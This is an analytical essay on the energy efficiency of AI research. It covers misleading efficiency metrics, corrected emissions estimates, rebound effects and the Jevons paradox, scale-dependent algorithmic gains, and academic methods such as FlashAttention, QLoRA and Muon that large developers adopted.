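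GPUs also work best on large calculations that they can split among thousands of small processors. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, describe a technique that replaces one big matrix multiplication with several small ones. It can cut FLOPs by 75% and still run slower on a GPU, because Nvidia's software handles the single large multiplication better. A chip can in principle skip the zeros that pruning leaves in a model, but finding them takes time, so the speed-up is much smaller than the cut in FLOPs. The software that sends work to the GPU can also be a bottleneck, as *The Framework Tax* (2023) argues, and a faster GPU then sits idle for longer.

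Which model is most efficient can therefore depend on the measure used. EfficientNet, an image model that Google optimised for FLOPs, was among the best designs for its parameter count and FLOPs. But when Dehghani and colleagues compared published models by speed on a GPU, Swin Transformer did better.

Dehghani and colleagues, who all worked at Google, warn that researchers can mislead readers, even unintentionally, by reporting only the measures that favour their method. They also object to claims that a new method nearly matches an old one with much less training. The old method's developers may have tuned it for the highest final accuracy, and with different settings it might reach the new method's accuracy with just as little training. FLOPs are more reliable for comparing larger and smaller versions of one design, where the measures mostly agree.

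A method can save time by doing more arithmetic. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published in 2022, speeds up a central step in language models by recalculating some numbers instead of storing and fetching them. In one of their tests, FLOPs rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion while running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. A referee who ranked methods by FLOPs, as Schwartz and colleagues recommended, would have placed FlashAttention below the slower method.

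### The five-car estimate

Google later calculated that the most famous estimate of AI's emissions was 88 times too high. The estimate came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, in which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) measured the power that several language models drew during training. They then estimated each model's emissions from published training times, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58 and the average carbon intensity of the American grid. For one training run of a large Transformer, they estimated 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide. The famous figure was for the search that found the Evolved Transformer, which they put at 626,155 pounds (284 tonnes), about five times the lifetime emissions of a car.

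Patterson and colleagues estimated the search's emissions at 3.2 tonnes. Google had run it with small versions of the model, on its own chips and in an efficient data centre, whereas Strubell and colleagues had assumed larger models, ordinary GPUs and average conditions. Three of the Google authors had designed the search, so they knew how it was run, but they also had an interest in a lower figure. Strubell's team had to rely on what Google had published. Their mistake is a good argument for the "price tag" that Schwartz and colleagues wanted on every paper.

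The estimate has also been misinterpreted. *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) still presents it as the footprint of training a single model, but the estimate was for a search that used as much computation as thousands of training runs.

Strubell and colleagues' figures for one of their own projects are more useful for judging academic research. They logged every job behind a prize-winning language system, and the 4,789 jobs kept about 60 GPUs busy over 172 days. Training the final model once emitted about 39 pounds of carbon dioxide, but the whole project used about 82,000 kilowatt-hours and emitted 78,468 pounds, or 36 tonnes.

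### Savings of "up to 115%"

The 2023 review by Verdecchia and colleagues reports energy savings of 13% to 115%. A method can't save more than 100% of the energy originally used, so the 115% figure can't be a percentage of that amount.

The review credits the 115% to *Exploring Energy and Accuracy Tradeoff in Structure Simplification* (2018), a study by Boyu Zhang, Azadeh Davoodi and Yu Hen Hu. Its abstract reports an energy reduction of up to "11.50×", which probably became 115% by mistake. The underlying numbers appear in Zhang (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems*, a doctoral thesis. The energy needed to classify one image fell from 288.88 to 25.11 microjoules, and 288.88 divided by 25.11 is 11.5. The saving is therefore

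1 − 25.11 / 288.88 = 0.913, or about 91%.

The review's highest figure is then 97%, for a technique that simplifies the inputs to decision trees, a much older kind of model than neural networks.

A 91% saving is still large, but it comes from LeNet5, a small 1990s network that reads handwritten digits. Zhang calculated the energy from the number of operations and memory accesses instead of measuring it. About 96% of the original energy went on reading external memory, so most of the saving came from shrinking the model rather than from less arithmetic. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 97.3%, tripling the error rate, though retraining recovered almost all of the loss. The same technique reduced memory by less than half on CaffeNet, a copy of AlexNet.

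The other savings in the review also call for caution. Only 27 of the 98 studies gave a percentage saving, and 17 of those reported at least 50%. Researchers whose methods saved little have less reason to publish a number, so these 27 studies probably achieved larger savings than the rest. Seventy-three studies were laboratory experiments, and only six tested a method in a real setting. Academics alone wrote most of the studies, though 20 had authors from both universities and companies. Verdecchia and colleagues call the savings highly promising but leave it to future work to determine whether companies achieve them in practice.

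### Changing the prompt

Cutting computation in one part of a system can increase it in another. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a shorter prompt should need less energy. Prompt compression uses a small model to delete tokens that seem unimportant. In March 2026, Johnson tested it on programming, mathematics and general-knowledge questions and published a detailed comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat.

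The effect of prompt compression on energy use depended on the provider. After compression removed 70% of each prompt, DeepSeek's average answer grew from 21 tokens to 798 and its estimated energy use rose by 2,140%, while GPT-4o-mini's estimated energy use rose by 22%. With half of each prompt removed, GPT-4o-mini's fell by 26% and DeepSeek's rose by 753%.

Prompt compression also made the answers much less accurate. When it removed just 30% of the prompt, the average pass rate fell from 26% to 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini's energy use per request barely changed at that level, but if its pass rate fell as much as the average, it used about 18 times as much energy per correct answer.

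Johnson couldn't measure the companies' electricity use, so she or he estimated energy from token counts, assuming that an output token uses four times as much energy as an input token. The formula was typically wrong by 35–40% when checked against models running on local hardware. An error of that size could account for GPT-4o-mini's changes but not for DeepSeek's. The absolute figures are not credible. Johnson's estimate for GPT-4o-mini is 0.0066 joules per request, while Google reports 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules, for a typical text prompt to its Gemini models. The study is best read as a finding about the length of answers, which Johnson could count directly.

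Alonso-Robisco, Esparcia and Jareño (2026), in *On the Carbon Footprint of Economic Research*, had an AI assistant help write code for sorting papers by topic, then measured the code's running time and estimated its emissions. General requests in the prompt for green code had no reliable effect, but explicit limits on what the code should compute and when it should stop produced large, stable reductions with practically equivalent results. The measurements exclude the energy the assistant used to write the code.

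### How much of AI's electricity goes to research?

The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, around 1.5% of all electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals cover all data-centre uses, including email and video. Companies publish too little data to determine AI's share precisely, but the researcher Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in 2025 that AI might already account for up to a fifth of data-centre power and could approach half by the end of that year.

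Academic research accounts for a small part of AI's electricity use. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers over three years. If each paper had used 46 GPUs, the study's mean for foundation models, and run them continuously for 123 days, its median project length, the papers would have used about 0.95 terawatt-hours a year, at 0.6 kilowatts per GPU including overheads. That is 0.2% of data-centre electricity in 2024, or about 1% of AI's if AI used a fifth of the total. With the median of four GPUs, the share of AI's electricity falls to about 0.1%.

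This estimate leaves out rejected papers and smaller conferences, but it includes papers from industry and assumes that GPUs never sit idle. Even if the true figure were several times higher, halving the electricity used in academic research would hardly change AI's total. The respondents to the 2021 survey who called the footprint of their research negligible were therefore right about their own experiments.

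It is less clear how the rest divides between company research, training and inference. Patterson and colleagues trace the common claim that inference takes 80–90% to 2019 estimates from Nvidia and Amazon. Both estimates describe computing workload, not electricity, and Amazon gave its figure when announcing servers with its own inference chip. Carole-Jean Wu and colleagues at Facebook reported in 2022 that experiments took about 10% of the company's AI power capacity, training 20% and inference 70%.

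Research at frontier AI developers may use a lot of electricity, even though academic research does not. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on inference in 2024, less than half of what it spent on computing for research and development. These figures measure spending rather than electricity, and they cover only one fast-growing company.

Whether a method saves energy depends on how a model's energy use is split between training and inference. Patterson and colleagues consider a model that takes twice as much energy to train but 20% less to run. If training used 10 units and inference 90, training would rise to 20 and inference would fall to 72, reducing the total from 100 to 92. Anyone who counted only training would reject this model, even though it uses less energy overall. Half of the 98 studies in Verdecchia and colleagues' review covered only training, and 17 covered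 only inference.

### Why adoption matters more than the lab's own footprint

A lab with low emissions can still reduce emissions substantially if other people use its method. Google's search for the Evolved Transformer emitted 3.2 tonnes, and Patterson and colleagues calculate that using the resulting design to train one chatbot, Meena, avoided 48 tonnes, fifteen times as much. They were assessing their own employer's work, and they assume that Google would otherwise have trained Meena with the older design. The general argument doesn't depend on this example.

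Suppose an academic project uses 80,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as Strubell's did, and finds a way to cut the energy of each prompt by 10%. At Google's 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, that saves 0.024 watt-hours each time. The savings would match the project's electricity use after 3.3 billion prompts, which a service answering a billion a day would reach in less than four days. If only one such project in a hundred succeeded, the service would need about 11 months to save as much electricity as all hundred used. This assumes the number of prompts stays the same, though cheaper answers may attract more prompts.

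If nobody adopts its method, the same project has used 80,000 kilowatt-hours and saved nothing. The argument is a reason to reject the view that academic efficiency research is too small to matter, but it doesn't show that any particular project saves energy. By the same argument, a lab's own electricity use is a poor measure of its work. A lab that halves its electricity use and produces nothing anyone adopts has done much less for the climate than one that doubles it and makes a widely used system more efficient.

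FlashAttention shows that universities can produce more efficient methods. PyTorch, the software that many researchers and companies use to build neural networks, now includes it. The electricity saved by FlashAttention is harder to estimate, because companies might have developed something similar themselves. If they would have done so a year later, the academic version should get credit for only one year's savings.

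Few Green AI studies make their methods easy to adopt. Verdecchia and colleagues found that only 15 of the 98 studies they reviewed released a tool, and 85 addressed only academic readers. Citation counts wouldn't show much about how widely a method is used, because engineers can use it without citing it, and a paper may cite it only as background. The most direct evidence would come from companies that run models for the public, if they reported which published methods they use and how much electricity a request took before and after each change, for answers of the same quality.

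## Does greater efficiency reduce total energy use?

If a more efficient method makes each prompt cheaper, people may send more of them. The rebound effect is the part of the expected energy saving that is lost to this extra use.

Economists measure rebound as the percentage of the expected energy saving that is lost. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run, a rebound of 30%, and by 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 50%. A rebound of 100% would cancel the saving entirely. A rebound above 100%, meaning that energy use rises, is called the Jevons paradox after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

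A rebound is direct when a company asks a cheaper chatbot more questions, and indirect when it spends the savings on something else, such as flights. *Expert Assessment* (2025) also describes a "spare time rebound effect", which comes from the time people save. Indirect effects are hard to trace.

### A simple model

Total energy = energy per task × number of tasks

Suppose a new method divides the energy per task by k, and the price of a task falls by the same factor. Price elasticity, written e, measures how strongly use responds to price. At e = 0.7, a 1% price cut raises use by about 0.7%. If the price falls by a factor of k, the number of tasks grows by a factor of k^e, and total energy changes by a factor of

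(1/k) × k^e = k^(e − 1)

For a tenfold efficiency gain (k = 10), the results are:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 times as many | Falls by half | 45% |
| 1.0 | 10 times as many | Unchanged | 100% |
| 1.2 | 16 times as many | Rises by 58% | 165% |

The Jevons paradox occurs only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. The model also assumes that this elasticity stays the same over a tenfold price change, that people keep doing the same kind of task, and that sellers pass the whole saving on to buyers.

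It also assumes that the price falls as much as the energy does. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists GPU computing, memory bandwidth and energy as the costs of serving a model, so electricity is only part of the bill. If electricity were a tenth of the bill, a chip that used 90% less of it but cost the same to buy would lower the price by only 9%. Even at e = 1.2, use would rise by 12% and total energy would fall by 89%. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation also frees GPU time, so it cuts most of the bill and can cause a much larger rebound. Schwartz and colleagues wanted to encourage methods of this second kind.

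Finally, the model assumes that companies can get enough chips and electricity to serve the extra demand. In 2026 that was doubtful. The International Energy Agency's update *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* describes a scramble for electricity, grid connections and chips. As Skarlatos's account of GPU savings suggested, a company that already runs every GPU it can power and still has customers waiting will use a more efficient method to do more work with the same electricity. A university lab whose four GPUs run day and night will probably likewise use a faster method to run more experiments.

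### The critics' case

Several researchers doubt that efficiency can make AI sustainable. According to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, *Efficiency is Not Enough*, by Wright and colleagues, objects that people confuse energy efficiency with carbon efficiency, and carbon efficiency with environmental sustainability. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also cite the paper on rebound effects.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give DeepSeek as an example. Training its V3 model took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours that Meta needed for a comparable model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The low figure attracted many more people to DeepSeek's models, and it may have persuaded companies and countries that they could afford to build their own, which would mean more data centres. This is awkward for Green AI, because its founding paper wanted more people to be able to build models, and wider participation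 is one of the ways a rebound happens.

*From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) responds to a prediction by Patterson and colleagues that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink. It argues that a more efficient model doesn't imply lower total consumption, and that the reverse is "highly plausible". In 2024 Google reported that its emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mainly because its data centres used more energy. But the paper acknowledges that people have raised this alarm before. Forecasts of soaring electricity use during the dot-com boom proved wrong, partly because they overlooked improvements in data-centre efficiency.

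Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) argue in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* that demand for compute is outgrowing improvements in hardware. The number of parameters in large models doubles every five months, while the cost of a gigabyte of memory has hardly changed in a decade. AlexNet was efficient enough for graduate students with GPUs to beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors, and researchers then used the same approach to build ever larger models. However, Varoquaux and colleagues attribute the growth in demand more to higher spending on AI than to cheaper computation. This fits the Jevons paradox only if cheaper computation caused the higher spending, which could instead have come from investors' enthusiasm.

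Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, argue that demand for computation no longer has a natural limit. Between 2010 and 2018, the computation done in data centres grew by 550% while their electricity use grew by only about 6%. Wiesner and colleagues attribute this to better technology and to saturated demand, since people can watch only so many videos. Earlier language models were also limited by the supply of human writing to learn from. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, can keep improving if they take more steps or train on their own attempts. Even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, Wiesner and colleagues expect developers would use the gains for deeper reasoning and larger deployments.

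Another argument is that hardware and buildings have little room left for efficiency gains. The largest operators' data centres have a power usage effectiveness of about 1.1, so removing all remaining overhead would save only 9% of their energy. This argument looks premature, since the IEA reports that better software and hardware have recently cut the energy used per AI task at least tenfold each year.

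The claim about unlimited demand also needs qualifying, because more computation may always improve an answer, but customers must think the improvement is worth paying for. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. In December 2025, about 90% of the tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on an index of ability, although the best available model scored above 0.7. Customers chose the weakest models for translation and trivia, and much stronger ones for programming and science. Wiesner and colleagues may be right about customers who use models for programming and science, but many who use them for translation and trivia already seem to have all the reasoning they want to buy.

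### How strongly does use respond to price?

Demirer and colleagues also estimated the elasticity that the simple model needs. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, so the researchers could track how each seller's daily token sales changed with its price while the model stayed the same. Their preferred estimate was 1.11, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5. Across that range, the simple model predicts that a tenfold efficiency gain could do anything from halving total energy use to increasing it 3.5-fold.

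The estimate also overstates how much total use responds to price. When a customer switches to a cheaper seller, that seller's sales rise but total use doesn't. Some of this switching may not involve a decision, because OpenRouter can send requests to cheap sellers automatically. The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, so Demirer and colleagues read their result as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They don't rule it out in the long run, since companies need time to decide how to use cheaper AI.

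*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents an elasticity above 1 as empirical support for the Jevons paradox. But that figure comes from a simulated market in which the price suddenly halves, so it depends on how the simulation represents customers.

In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest new model, by about 80% and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. OpenRouter was already selling both at half price, so the total discounts reached 90% and 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily token use before and during the offer, which ran from 27 July to 14 August. Use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. Luna's customers paid a tenth of the old price per token but spent about 38% more in total, which suggests a price elasticity above 1.

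That reading has three problems. First, OpenRouter calculates that about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other developers, so some of the new tokens probably replaced work that other models would have done. Second, the models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the offer began and were still gaining users. In the six days after it ended, customers paid twice as much per token, yet average daily use was 38% higher than during the offer, so something other than price was driving growth. Third, a discount doesn't reduce the electricity needed to process a token, so the episode can show only how customers respond to a low price.

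It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's 80% price cut for Luna came from efficiency. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* credits one piece of software engineering with helping to cut serving costs by 20%. Other savings may explain the rest, but Axios also mentions pressure from cheap Chinese models. OpenAI expects the lower prices to increase use, since it describes them as making high-volume work "economical at much greater scale".

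### Falling prices and rising electricity use

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 fell to about a thousandth of its original level in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid stayed roughly level during 2025, at about $1 per million prompt tokens, because they kept moving to better models. Setting k = 1,000 in the simple model would therefore greatly exaggerate how much cheaper AI has become for its users.

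Prices for leading models have even risen. The investor Tunguz, in *There’s not enough AI*, reports that the price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations. If people buy more at higher prices, they are presumably paying for new abilities. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, which summarises a workshop of economists, is consistent with this, reporting that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of a rival developer's models.

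Data centres have kept using more electricity. According to the IEA, they used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before, and consumption at AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The agency still expects the total to roughly double by 2030.

These totals do not necessarily confirm the Jevons paradox, although an elasticity calculated from them would appear to. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025 and AI's electricity use rose by 50%, people ran 15 times as many tasks. An elasticity of about 1.18 would produce that increase.

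But the same calculation gives 1.03 for 2010 to 2018, the period that Wiesner and colleagues cite as an example of stability. The calculation treats all growth in those years as a response to efficiency, although people took up video streaming and social media for many reasons besides the price of computing. It has the same flaw for 2025, when major AI providers reported three times as many users as a year earlier and many people moved to video generation and to agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The IEA says such tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer.

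Measuring rebound requires knowing how much AI people would have used without the efficiency gain. If use would have grown 15-fold anyway, the tenfold gain limited the increase in electricity use to 50% instead of 1,400%. If use wouldn't have grown at all without the gain, efficiency caused the whole increase. The totals would be the same in both cases. *Expert Assessment* cites Meta's experience as a clear case of rebound, because the company's electricity use for AI kept rising as efficiency gains encouraged new uses. Meta's engineers were well placed to observe this, but their account doesn't show how many of those uses would have appeared anyway.

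Greater efficiency has probably caused some, but not all, of the growth in AI use. It must have caused some because certain current uses, such as agents that read thousands of pages for one task, would be unaffordable at 2023 prices. Whether this added use has cancelled the energy savings is unknown.

### What a grant can promise

People who ask more questions because answers are cheap presumably benefit from the extra use. But users get most of that benefit, while the emissions affect everyone, so the extra answers don't fulfil a promise to cut emissions.

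Suppose an applicant promises to cut the energy per task by 20% (k = 1.25). If every user adopts the method and the price per task also falls by 20%, total energy use falls by 6.5% at a demand elasticity of 0.7 and rises by 4.6% at 1.2. Nobody knows which elasticity is closer to the truth, so the applicant can reasonably promise the 20% cut per task but not a reduction in AI's total energy use. Germany's environment ministry was therefore right to ask its applicants about rebound.

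An applicant could make a stronger environmental case by choosing work where demand can't grow much. A hospital that uses a model to check each scan once won't take ten times as many scans just because the model is cheaper to run. Energy savings that hardly affect the price of computing, such as those from better cooling, are also less likely to be offset by greater use than savings in computation, provided the operator doesn't use the spare electricity to run more chips.

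For general-purpose chatbots and agents, efficiency alone is a weak basis for promising sustainability. Wiesner and colleagues want to combine it with caps on resource use or taxes on environmental damage. A binding cap on energy would prevent rebound from pushing total use above the limit, and more efficient methods would let people do more within it.

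## Do efficiency results from small experiments carry over to the largest models?

University labs usually test a new training method on small models. A method that halves the computation at that scale could save more than half in a frontier model, or much less. A lab with four GPUs can help make the largest models cheaper to train only if its results hold at compute budgets thousands or millions of times larger than its own.

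### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If an old method takes 100 GPU-hours to reach a certain score and a new one takes 50, the gain is 2.

The gain from a more efficient method may depend on the compute budget. If f(C) is the gain at a budget of C, the new method needs only C / f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. If f(C) is the same at every budget, a large developer can rely on a gain that a lab measured on a small model. Otherwise the method is scale-dependent, and a small experiment understates its value to a large developer if the gain grows with compute, or overstates it if the gain shrinks.

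### Where did a 22,000-fold gain come from?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods were responsible. They began with a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving a step that keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range. A newer optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters during training) gave 1.67, and a better way of encoding word order gave 1.44. Every other change gave less than 1.2.

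Even these figures exaggerate the total. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement from an LSTM, the standard language model design before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine might run worse there than it did in a Model T, so the test would give the modern engine too much credit. For the same reason, a developer may not get the 1.5-fold gain that a paper reports for one component if the rest of their system is different.

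Some improvements were hard to test at this size, so the team took estimates from other research. They assumed a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, a threefold gain from better training data, and a 1.6-fold gain from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9-fold gain, these give a total of about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

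Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

Transformer error = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM error = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

C is the training compute in FLOPs, and 1.9 is the error that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4. But modern and early Transformers had almost the same exponent, so the components added after 2017 gave roughly the same small gain at every size.

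The other scale-dependent change was in how to divide extra compute between model size and training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a bigger model. With 100 times the compute, their formula makes the model 29 times larger and the training data only 3.5 times larger. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each, an approach now known as Chinchilla scaling. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The two approaches perform similarly at those sizes, which made the error hard to detect.

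Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute budgets, the move to Transformers gave a 352-fold efficiency gain, Chinchilla scaling gave 3.7-fold, and improvements that don't depend on scale gave 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two scale-dependent changes, together gave 1,309-fold. Because gains multiply, the team compares them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 88% of the estimated total (log 1,309 / log 3,360 = 0.88). That total still differs from Ho's estimate by a factor of 6.5.

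The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but only because developers train them with more compute each year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the same models show a constant twofold gain.

### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as BLOOM. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from there to budgets tens of thousands of times larger, so a small error in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the logarithmic total across that range, so it is safer to conclude that they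 dominate than to rely on the figure of 88%. Few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might narrow their gap with Transformers.

That share may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. The gain is 7-fold at 10²² FLOPs in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. Such disagreement is typical of the subject. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by almost a factor of ten.

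Better data may have the opposite pattern and help less as models grow. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined public training recipes and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Four A100 GPUs at 40% of their maximum speed could finish a run of that size in about six hours, so universities can do this work. But Patel and Han suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the data helped at small compute budgets, but not filtering at all was best when there was enough compute.

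Small experiments would have revealed some of the big advances. Even in tiny models, an early Transformer was about six times as efficient as an LSTM, a far larger gain than any later component brought. But small experiments would probably have missed the benefit of Chinchilla scaling. Some labs can also measure how a gain changes with model size instead of reporting it at only one size. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017.

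### Academic methods that large developers use

FlashAttention, a Stanford method that does extra arithmetic to reduce memory traffic, is the clearest case of a university result that carried over to the largest models. In a Transformer, attention compares every token with every other, so 1,000 tokens produce a table of a million scores and 10,000 tokens produce 100 million. Ordinary software writes this table to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) split the work into blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory and never stored the whole table. In one test, this reduced memory traffic from 40.3 gigabytes to 4.4.

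*FlashAttention* (2022) trained a large version of BERT 15% faster than the existing speed record, and GPT-2 up to three times as fast as common software did. With the improved version in *FlashAttention-2* (2023), models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters trained up to 2.8 times as fast as without the method. There is good reason to expect such savings in larger models too, because the table of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length whatever the size of the model.

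Large developers have adopted FlashAttention. PyTorch's *FlashAttention-3* reports that most software libraries for Transformers use the method. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) confirms that OpenAI used it to train both openly released models. The larger one has 117 billion parameters and took 2.1 million GPU-hours to train. OpenAI doesn't report how much time FlashAttention saved, but if it shortened the larger model's training by a tenth, it saved about 230,000 GPU-hours, which is more than six years of work for a lab with four GPUs.

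A compute-equivalent gain based on FLOPs doesn't count FlashAttention's speedup, because FlashAttention saves time without reducing arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their totals leave out such advances, so their finding of modest small-scale gains doesn't show that academic efficiency research achieved little.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Washington, solved a problem that mainly affects small labs. Fine-tuning a model of 65 billion parameters, or adapting it to a new task, normally took more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. *QLoRA* reduced this to less than 48 gigabytes, which fits on one professional GPU, by storing the original parameters at 4 bits each, leaving them unchanged, and training only a small set of additional parameters called adapters. At 4 bits, 65 billion parameters take up about 33 gigabytes, compared with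 130 at the usual 16 bits.

"QLoRA: Efficient Finetuning of Quantized LLMs" reports that its best model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a chatbot test after 24 hours of finetuning on one GPU, but it also warns that such tests are unreliable. The memory saving is easier to trust, but it doesn't make the original training cheaper, and a company with thousands of GPUs already had enough memory.

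Evidence that the largest developers use QLoRA is weaker. Meta called the method behind its compressed Llama 3.2 models QLoRA, but that method combined adapters with training that simulates low precision. PyTorch distinguishes this combination from QLoRA, so Meta's models are evidence that it used a related technique rather than QLoRA itself.

Muon is an optimiser that began outside both universities and the largest companies. Keller Jordan and several collaborators published it on Jordan's website in 2024, after using it to set speed records for training a small model similar to GPT-2. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon needed about half the training compute of AdamW, the usual optimiser. Moonshot also trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a modified version of Muon. By August of that year, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) described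 Muon as starting to displace AdamW.

Researchers disagree about how well Muon's gain holds up. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared optimisers after carefully tuning each one. The advantage of Muon and similar methods over AdamW fell from about 1.4-fold in models with 100 million parameters to 1.1-fold in models with 1.2 billion. They also found that earlier researchers had often compared new optimisers with a badly tuned AdamW. Moonshot's adoption of Muon shows that it works in a very large model, but doesn't establish how much compute it saved.

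### Can companies' AI systems do this research?

Companies increasingly use AI to look for efficiency gains. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes variations of a program, other software tests them, and a fixed procedure chooses which to develop further. Google DeepMind reported that one result recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that another cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster.

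Nvidia then gave the language model more control. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 decide what to read, change and test. They asked it to speed up attention on Nvidia's B200 GPU, where experts had already spent months on the leading programs. Over seven days without human help, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions. The final version was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, the latest version of FlashAttention, and up to 3.5% faster than Nvidia's own software.

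The agent's largest gains came on causal attention, where each token can use only the tokens before it. Without that restriction, the differences on shorter texts were too small to distinguish from measurement noise. But the agent needed only about 30 more minutes to adapt its program to another common form of attention. People are still finding improvements of similar size. Stashuk, Yu and Shah, who work at Meta and Colfax Research, beat FlashAttention-4 by 7.3% on average in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026).

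An academic group that spends a year making an existing program 5% faster on current chips now risks losing to an agent that runs for a week. The original idea behind FlashAttention brought a much larger gain than such tuning, and Nvidia's agent could learn from FlashAttention-4's source code. Academics can therefore probably contribute more by developing new approaches than by refining old ones. That advantage may not last, since nothing in these results shows that AI systems are limited to refinements. University labs can use such systems too, but they need access to the latest GPUs to test the code they produce.

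### Who gains when training becomes cheaper?

Schwartz and colleagues hoped that efficiency would let people without large budgets take part in AI research. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) examined a similar hope about methods that need less data. They distinguished an access effect, in which people can reach the same performance with fewer resources, from a performance effect, in which people get better performance from the same resources. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied the distinction to compute.

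The access effect can be large. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because methods improved and hardware got cheaper. But large developers use the same improvements to train better models, so they can stay ahead while others reach what used to be the frontier.

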